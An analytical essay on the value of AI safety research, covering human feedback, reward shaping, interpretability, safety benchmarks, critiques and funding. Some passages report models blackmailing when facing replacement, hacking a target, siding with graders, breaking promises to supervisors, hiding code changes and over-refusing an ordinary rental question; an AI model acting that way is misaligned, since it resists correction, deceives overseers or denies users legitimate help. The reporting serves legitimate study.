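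Learning from human feedback is the best example of a method that carried over. In June 2017, the month Google researchers published the transformer, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed a person pairs of short video clips, asked which looked more like a backflip, and trained a reward model on about 900 of these comparisons. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. The robot's small network had very little in common with a large language model, but the method only needed a system that could learn from a score. The method's main weakness, its reliance on human judgment, also carried over. People can easily compare two backflips but are much less reliable at comparing two long arguments about physics.

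Theories of ideal rational agents have done much worse. MIRI's logical induction was a mathematical advance, but no leading company is known to train or test its models with it. In 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Transformer lists "AIs will be rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims endorsed by LessWrong, the forum where many of these researchers publish.

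One idea from that tradition that may still prove right is instrumental convergence, the claim that a capable machine will prefer to keep itself running and acquire resources. Russell also makes this claim, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks it is basically correct. Planning means choosing intermediate goals that help with the final one, and companies train models intensively to plan. The experiments in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail fit the claim, though researchers had set up those situations on purpose.

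The fixed-goal picture is best known from Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, in which a superintelligence turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Present models are very different. They can imitate many kinds of character, and rewording a request can change what they seem to be after. Claude sometimes tried to end the hacking exercise early, which a single-minded maximiser of captured data would not have done. Defenders of the picture can reply that Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, and that he mainly wanted to show that a very intelligent system could have a worthless goal. They can also point to o3, which sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. The picture could become more accurate if further training makes models more single-minded, but one training run is weak evidence that it does.

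The record gives some support to the view of safety research as basic science. The work on reward gaming and human feedback assumed only that a system learns from a score, which remained true when the design changed. The rational-agent and fixed-goal ideas were predictions about what sort of mind the learning would produce, and those predictions have mostly not held so far. I would not put much weight on a pattern in four cases chosen with hindsight. The first two ideas may also have lasted because researchers could test them from the start and correct their mistakes, rather than because the ideas were general.

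The design also changed less than it could have, since gradient descent still trains networks in 2026 as it did in 2016. A superintelligence that learned in a very different way would be a harder test than any these ideas have faced.

### AI research thirty years ago

Sceptics compare today's models with symbolic AI, the hand-written rules of thirty years ago, and the comparison has some merit. An engineer could fix a symbolic program's mistake by reading the rules and correcting the faulty one, but that experience is little help with a neural network.

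But people also studied learning systems in the 1990s, and some of what they found still applies. In 1998 two researchers in Copenhagen, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, described a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. At one stage they rewarded it for getting closer and did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles, collecting the reward each time it came round. The following year Andrew Ng, who later made the comparison with Mars, worked out with Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell how to give such hints safely. Assign each situation s a number Φ(s), such as how close the bicycle is to the goal, and for every move from s to s′ pay a bonus of

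F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the program discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, a circle ends at the number it started from, so its bonuses add up to zero and riding in circles earns nothing. They proved that bonuses of this form never change which behaviour is best.

The theorem does not depend on how the learner works inside, so it holds for a transformer as well as for the bicycle program. It only protects against badly chosen hints, and does not help when the main reward is wrong, as it often is with human ratings. Still, people who studied reward in the 1990s learned something that lasted, which is mostly not true of those who studied hand-written rules.

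This is easier for a funder to see now than it was then. Many able people in the 1990s expected symbolic methods to prove the most successful. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, research on their peculiarities could lose its relevance, as research on rules did, while research on learning in general would be more likely to stay relevant.

### Beyond human level

Irving's doubts would apply even if superintelligence came from the same methods as today's models. Developers train these models largely on work that people or their tools can judge, so training mostly reinforces good answers. Once models do work that nobody can judge, training may reinforce answers that only look good. Irving expects a "phase shift" somewhere between human level and superintelligence, and points out that all existing data come from before that shift.

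He gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After they trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions without racism but would readily write horribly racist poems. Good behaviour had not spread from one task to the other, even though both were well within human ability. Developers who read a racist poem can change the data or the algorithm, but they might not notice that anything was wrong with superhuman work.

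Irving says that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, expected the opposite when the two discussed the question at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise.

Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, put a version of Amodei's case to him, arguing that Sparrow was a weak model and that a model capable enough to be dangerous would surely grasp that a rule against racism covers poems. Irving answered that Claude Fable had recently refused to help with an ordinary question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. This is not a very good answer, since the refusal may have come from a separate filter, and excessive caution is a different fault anyway. He could have said that a model can understand a rule and still not follow it. The late version of o3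 that usually broke its promise to a supervisor presumably understood the promise. Strong generalisation can also spread bad behaviour, as when training on insecure code led GPT-4o to express hostile opinions about people.

Reed also raised an argument from Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, that companies will mostly train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month. Nobody can take over the world in a month, the argument goes, so the training will never reward trying. Irving thinks this is completely wrong, because a plan that takes years can consist of parts that each take less than a week. On this view, a 27-hour time horizon does not limit a model to 27-hour plans. Whether a longer plan succeeds depends a lot on how well the model corrects its mistakes. If a plan has 50 parts and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan works about once in 200 attempts,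 unless the model notices the failures and tries again.

Models have already overtaken people at some things. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. But a program can check the answers to those tasks, so the results don't provide the missing data on Irving's worry, which is about work that nobody can check. On tasks that call for judgement, METR found that models still did worse than people.

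Irving builds small experiments around a problem he expects to appear later. When two current models debate, for instance, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours. Tests with these models could therefore miss problems that arise only in long debates. Barnes found the problem of obfuscated arguments by using people as the debaters, because they were a better stand-in for a future system than the AI of the time. The method works only for problems that somebody has thought of, and a sceptic would expect the worst ones to be unforeseen.

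### Safe because weak

AI companies already have to decide how far evidence from one model applies to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models have no severe hidden misalignment, partly on the grounds that its earlier models seemed to have none. It also acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes.

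In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they may have missed evidence in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

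If METR is right, the safety of the July models is poor evidence about their successors, because the main reason those models are safe will disappear as models improve. That may happen soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's later study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

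In its review, METR attributed the safety of present models more to their weakness than to ten years of safety research. This implies that nobody has yet had to rely on the research, but not that it will fail on stronger models.

### Apes and scheming

Some of the field's most alarming findings might not be true even of present models. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace believed that a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky had learned to combine signs into something like sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely copying his teachers or responding to their prompts.

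Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study scheming are making similar mistakes by relying too much on striking anecdotes, describing models in terms of human motives, and lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Many of these researchers belong to a close community that already expects dangerous AI, which Summerfield and colleagues say makes them "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours" (quoted in Transformer). Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

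The criticism applies to some work more than to other work. Anthropic has collected cases in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting for them. These cases help developers decide what to guard against, but like the chimpanzee Nim's best sentences, they do not show how often the behaviour occurs or what causes it. The criticism applies much less to Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, because of its controls. Bias inside companies can also favour optimistic claims about AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier there to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides.

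Irving would reply that the motive hardly matters, because a model that takes over the world while playing a role does as much harm as one that means it. This is right about the harm, but the cause still matters for predicting what a model will do. Changing the prompt may stop a model that misbehaves because the prompt resembles a thriller, but it may not stop one that wants to avoid replacement.

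Experiments can sometimes distinguish between such explanations. Anthropic edited a transcript of one of the hacking incidents to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so a sincere belief that it was in a simulation can't be the whole explanation. But the model was still under instruction to hack, and Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives such an instruction. Running the experiment without that instruction would be a better guide to what stronger models might do unprompted.

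## Whether the knowledge would have come anyway, and whom it helps

Safety money can be poorly spent even on a finding that is correct and holds for stronger systems. Other researchers might have made the same finding a few months later for their own reasons, or companies might use it mainly to build stronger systems sooner. People who defend safety research as basic science have to answer both objections. The second is more serious, because if it is right, some of the work has done harm.

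### Who else studies learning

Many researchers want to know why neural networks work, and most of them have no interest in superintelligence. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied for decades when a learner will do well on new data. Others analyse infinitely wide networks, or search large networks for small ones that could have learned the same task alone. A sceptic can argue that the problem is not neglected, because so many people already work on it, and that since they have not solved it, a few more researchers motivated by safety probably won't either.

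Defenders of the field answer that trial and error has worked so well that companies have little reason to pay anyone to find out why a method works. They can just keep whatever scores best. Understanding therefore gets far less effort than its importance would suggest, and newcomers can still make easy discoveries.

Some discoveries in safety research seem more likely than others to have come anyway. Neel Nanda posted a first account of the network that does clock arithmetic in August 2022. In January 2023 Andrey Gromov, a physicist who was not working on safety, published exact formulas for the weights of a similar network, also built from cosines, so safety researchers seem to have been only months ahead. The insecure-code result is harder to imagine coming from elsewhere, because an engineer who trains a model to write code will test the code but has no reason to ask the model what it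 would do as ruler of the world.

### The citation record

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science that groups papers by citation links. They searched it for terms such as "reward learning" and "adversarial example", then read titles and abstracts to discard groups on other subjects, which left eight groups.

| Area | Papers | Typical subject |
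|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Inputs designed to fool a network |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | Ways to explain what a network has learned |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | Robots that learn from people |

That makes 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the 1.9 million in groups that were mostly about AI, a share small enough to suggest neglect. But Toner and Acharya thought much of the reward-learning work had motives other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. The most cited interpretability paper, from 2014, was about seeing what image-recognition networks respond to. European interest in interpretability may owe something to a privacy law that seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In 2000, Stuart Russell wrote one of the most cited papers on reward learning with Andrew Ng, who later dismissed fears of AI turning evil.

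So people outside AI safety had been working on some of its central subjects for years. The count also predates ChatGPT, and both fields have grown a lot since then.

A newer dataset covers work that safety researchers count as part of their field. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, collected 521 contributions from 2019 to 2025 and had a language model judge how far each one depended on frontier models, the most capable of their day. Of the 477 it could score, only 2.7% needed a frontier model for their main result, while 64.4% needed either no model or a less capable one. In interpretability, the share that needed no model or a less capable one was 86.5%.

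University researchers could therefore have done most of this work with the models they had. Companies with frontier models helped produce only 36% of the contributions whose origin was known, though 52% of the highly cited ones. The figures don't show whether anyone else would have done the work, since even an easy project can go undone for years. They are better evidence against the claim, often made by AI companies, that they have to build stronger models to learn how to make them safe. Stronger models helped with about a third of the contributions but were rarely necessary.

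### Old methods under new names

Some academics say that safety researchers are rediscovering what others already know. Transformer reports that specialists in language processing are frustrated with the many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. They complain that the newcomers ignore the main academic conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for the subject "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. In 2024 Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave lighthearted reasons why academics were joining in, including that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

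The complaint has some basis. One of the field's most popular tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. OpenAI's researchers used one to find the feature for morally dubious characters in misaligned models. The idea descends from sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain how the brain's visual cortex responds to images. Applying an old idea to a language model with billions of weights still takes real work, and scientists often borrow from each other. Work is wasted when people repeat experiments whose results they could have looked up.

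### DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests from a model's internal activity. In March 2025 the team reported that a linear probe did better, especially on requests unlike the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activity, fitted to labelled examples, and researchers had been using probes on neural networks for about a decade. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

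In December 2025 the team announced a broader change, which Transformer described as pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, as Nanda had done with the small network that adds. It now preferred to start from a particular safety problem, try simple methods first and measure whether they worked on a realistic task. It changed mainly because progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing, and because researchers without a realistic task to test against can easily persuade themselves that an attractive explanation is useful.

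This supports the academics' complaint, because an older and simpler tool performed better. It also moves one of the field's best-known teams away from Pasteur's use-inspired basic science and towards Edison's applied research, so the team's later work is a weaker example of basic science. But the test covered only one method and one use. A probe can find harmful intent only if researchers already have labelled examples of it, whereas they had wanted sparse autoencoders partly to find things nobody had thought to look for.

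### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Learning from human feedback is the most important case of safety research that helped companies build better products. Paul Christiano had argued since 2015 that people would probably start to align AI by training it to do what they judged good. He expected this to fail eventually, since people can't judge everything, and he wanted to work on fixes such as debate. But most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to doubted that anyone could afford to collect enough human judgements. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and set out to show that it was affordable.

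Others had tried something similar. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas described a way for a person to train a program by signalling approval or disapproval, and they later used it to teach a program to play Tetris. Christiano and his colleagues made the method efficient enough to train deep networks, including the one that did a backflip. An early attempt with language models had little success because the models were too weak. OpenAI's safety researchers tried again with GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2020 they trained a model to write summaries that people preferred to those written by humans.

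The commercial value became obvious in early 2022, when OpenAI used human feedback to train the InstructGPT models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which they thought was the fastest growth of any consumer app in history.

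### Christiano and his critics

Christiano (2023) defended the work in a LessWrong post that month, arguing that researchers usually have to solve the easy version of a problem before they can make progress on the hard one. For instance, nobody could measure how chatbots exploit a reward model until people trained chatbots with reward models. Debate and other proposals for supervising stronger systems also use many of the same techniques. He thought the commercial effect was small, because training on well-written example answers would have done almost as much, and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to them.

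Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly disagreed in the comments on the post. He thought that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. He thought people had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have noticed soon anyway.

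The evidence they had was poor. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and another trained with a reward model, but the second may also have had better data, which would make the comparison unfair. Weeks later Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening its users. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens to a product without reinforcement learning from human feedback, but he was guessing that Microsoft had left it out. Another commenter thought the company had simply trained the model badly.

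The two men disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and human feedback accounts for only part of them.

Another critic presented Christiano with a dilemma. If other people would have developed the method anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner is the main effect that anyone has in science, and that the harm has to be weighed against the good. A rough formula shows where the dilemma goes wrong. Suppose the work brings a method forward by T years. Let s be the benefit to safety of having the method for a year, and c the harm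 from a year of faster progress in AI. The value of the work is then roughly

T × (s − c).

The critic is right that the value is zero when T is zero. But when T is positive, the work does harm only if c is larger than s, and the critic assumes this without arguing for it.

Without the safety researchers, the method would probably have arrived later. About two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the only other company Habryka knew of with a system like ChatGPT was Anthropic, which had largely the same people. DeepMind had Sparrow, but Geoffrey Irving, who worked on it, had earlier worked on human feedback at OpenAI. But robotics researchers already knew the basic idea, and companies badly needed a way to make language models follow instructions. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, but ten years does not.

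It is harder to say whether s was larger than c. Christiano conceded that much of the safety work that was supposed to follow had not worked on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it turned out to need. He would therefore have lost less than he thought by waiting for other people to develop human feedback. But since 2022 many of the field's best experiments have used models trained with human feedback, and most of those experiments would have come later too.

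### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A company can also present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easy this is in *Safetywashing*. They gave 26 chatbots a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into a single capability score, the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

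They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. For n models, if d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If two rankings of five models are identical, ρ is 1, or 100%. If the top two models change places in one ranking, Σd² is 2 and ρ falls to 90%. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, ρ is −100%. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

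| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
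| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. Their criticism extended to ETHICS, which Hendrycks, the senior author, had helped to create.

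The choice of calibration measure could greatly change the correlation with accuracy. Calibration means that a model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%. The Brier score's correlation is high because it also rewards being right more often. If one model is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time, and another is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a much better Brier score.

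If a property improves whenever companies build a bigger model, researchers who work on it will mostly speed up something that would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues advised researchers to choose problems that persist or get worse as models grow. Flattery and knowledge of weapons both increased with scale, so they fit this advice.

One objection is that more capable models may also have had more safety training, so a correlation across past models could partly reflect companies' safety work. This is a good point, but it can't be the whole explanation, because base models, which have had no chatbot training, showed a correlation of 69.7% on TruthfulQA. The criticism of oversight research is less convincing. People who study debate often use QuALITY as a source of hard questions and compare ways of supervising the same model, so it doesn't matter for that purpose whether bigger models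 score higher. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular.

### Benchmarks since 2024

Several of the same researchers later built a test that separates honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models under pressure to lie and checked whether what the models said matched what they believed. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so companies won't solve this kind of problem by making models bigger. The researchers found that simple interventions on a model's internal activity improved honesty.

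By 2026 others were auditing tests of AI agents in a similar way. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared about 20 models and found that the more capable ones completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but did worse on a measure of misaligned behaviour (−0.44). Capability made almost no difference to how well models resisted jailbreaks. These numbers are rough because there were so few models, but they suggest that agents do not become safe just by becoming more capable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than would be expected from greater capability alone.

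There is still no agreed measure of safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same ability ranked models in much the same order, while those for the same safety property often did not. A word like "safety" may cover several different things, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad. But it lets a company quote whichever safety test its model does best on.

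### Safer products, faster progress

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, made a more general case against alignment research in 2025. He is very worried about superintelligence, but he thinks the main danger is the power that comes from understanding nature deeply, whoever holds it, and that most people worry about the wrong part. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern electronics and helped lead to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might find a cheap way to kill most of humanity, and it would hardly matter whether a machine or a doomsday cult used it.

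Nielsen argues that alignment doesn't remove this danger, because people can undo it. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Alignment also makes AI more pleasant and reliable, so companies sell more of it and build the next system sooner. The market already pays for that kind of safety, but not for the kind that protects everyone, such as controls on equipment for making DNA. Nielsen thinks people who want to reduce the risk should work on the second kind.

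Human feedback is the best example in support of Nielsen's claim about speed. Yet Christiano and Habryka, who disagreed about almost everything else, both estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release at weeks or a few months. Alignment research as a whole may have had a larger effect, but nobody has shown that it brought dangerous systems forward by years.

Inchul Yum made a similar argument, that aligned systems would be easier for malicious people to use. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini replies that the right comparison is between a world with alignment research and one where AI advances at its normal rate without it. Better surveillance, for example, would arrive in both worlds, so it doesn't count against alignment. The critic also has to subtract the catastrophes that alignment prevents from the harms it causes. Nielsen passes the first part of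 this test, because he claims that alignment makes a difference by speeding AI up. He has not shown that the harm from speed is greater than the benefit of keeping control.

Readers of Nielsen's essay raised two further objections. A machine that seized power might not need an exotic weapon, because it could take over the robots and infrastructure that people had given it to run. And if alignment succeeded, people could have a superintelligence refuse to develop dangerous technology, or have it help defend against such technology. Nielsen replies to the second objection that some government or company would build a system that would not refuse. If he is right, safety requires both alignment and the laws and institutions he wants.

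### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) take the suspicion of safety work to its extreme in *AI safety*, arguing that safety measures may make an AI failure worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so it is kinder to refuse. In their view, the same reasoning applies to safety measures if a serious AI failure is certain, failures get worse as systems become more powerful, and the measures postpone the first failure.

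An invented example shows how much depends on whether failure is certain. Suppose the damage an AI system could do doubles every year, and that without safety work the system fails after two years and does 4 units of damage. With safety work, it fails after five years and does 32. If failure is certain, the safety work makes the damage eight times greater. But if the work has a chance p of preventing the failure, the expected damage is 32 × (1 − p), which is less than 4 when p is above 87.5%. If the damage can't exceed 8 units, because there is nothing more to destroy, p only has to be above 50%.

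Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get good enough. The people who write the rules and operate the switches make mistakes. Near-perfect safety needs great precision, while almost any clumsy use of great power does damage. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it became more dangerous, the danger would sometimes exceed the protection by chance, and the later this happened, the worse it would be. These are reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a disaster is close to certain, as the argument requires.

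It also counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider this objection themselves, using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be on the town. They reply that destroying the village might lead people to protect the town, but concede that the matter is complicated. Their reply depends on people learning from disasters, much as LeCun expects engineers to learn from crashes. But they define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and few people would want to learn that way if they could learn the same thing from experiments.

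In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter admitted that the criticism applied to his own alignment methods, but added that companies seemed to be rushing ahead without any promising methods. If companies would keep building more powerful systems without such methods, withholding the methods does little to limit how powerful the systems become. Another commenter objected that the paper overlooks what many safety advocates now want most, which is to stop building more powerful systems. A pause delays failure without making the systems more powerful in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support, so they and the advocates of a pause may agree on this.

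## What is spent and what would be justified

Donors expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. That is hundreds of times the few million dollars that Bouchard would spend at first, but less than 1% of American investment in AI. Nobody can measure how much harm the money prevents, but we can calculate how much it would have to prevent to justify the spending.

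### Where the money comes from

More than half of the donors' money comes from Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and training for new people, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Some of these commitments cover several years, as Resolution's grant probably does, so the recipients will not spend all the money in 2026.

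Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and its figures are often best guesses. The totals below are sums of those figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
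| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Eight others | $67 million | $202 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

These totals overstate spending on technical research. They include policy work and training, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biological defences and the effects of AI on young people. Some money is counted twice because a few of the funders give to each other. For 2025, Manifund counted everything in two of Coefficient's funds, which is why its figure is higher than Coefficient's own.

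Figures for government spending are patchy. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, but some of the money came from companies and charities. In America, a joint programme of two federal science agencies offers universities about $1.5 million per project.

There seems to be no reliable figure for what AI companies spend on safety. Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people working on it might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and each costs $2 million a year in pay and computing, the companies spend $600 million a year. The headcount and the cost per person are both guesses, but they suggest that company spending is too large to leave out of the total.

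### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time technical researchers at 67 organisations, and another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical researchers and 100 people in the other roles. The 2025 technical count includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 50 at the AI Security Institute, as well as university groups.

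The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One noticed that the author had revised his figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers rather than 600. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. At the analysis's growth rate of 21% a year, the 600 would have grown to about 730.

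So the money has probably grown much faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the groups it funds to ask for more computing power and higher salaries. A critic could reasonably suspect that an extra dollar now achieves less than it did in 2024. Coefficient answers that organisations should grow before more donors arrive, because they need time to hire and plan. Those donors could be very rich. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) cites an estimate that potential giving to all causes is $37 billion to $100 billion a year, and asks how much of it AI safety could use well.

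### Compared with AI development

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts AI investment at about 1% of American GDP in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. That is roughly $310 billion a year. Donors therefore gave AI safety about $1 in 2025 for every $550 invested in AI. If AI investment stayed the same, their 2026 total would be $1 for every $170, but companies have probably raised their investment too.

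The comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research, because much of the investment pays for chips and buildings. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries a fairer comparison by counting research, using the companies' publications, but its author warns that these may not accurately reflect what the companies work on. A small share would not prove neglect, since there is no reason to expect the right amount of safety research to be a fixed fraction of development.

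### A price for a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death, removing the risk saves one life on average, so it is worth $10 million to the group, or $100,000 a person.

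GDP per person is about $86,000, so $100,000 is more than a year's output. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. The figure leaves out everyone not yet born. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. Paying that much to remove only a tenth of it would be a bad deal, so Jones built a model that includes how much the spending reduces the risk.

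### Jones's equation

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. They should keep shifting money to risk reduction until the last dollar does equal good in either use. This gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk and δ is the chance of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, V is about 180. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

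Jones first uses values he considers low, with η at 0.01, the risk at 1% and V at 180. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so s is about 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, some of the risk remains however much is spent, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. In the main case, the danger arrives in ten years, the risk is 1% and money could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

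| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

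Better methods don't always justify more spending. Little spending is worthwhile if it works badly, and less is needed if it works very well. Yearly spending can also be lower if the danger is further off, because the total is spread over more years.

The best amount to spend is zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

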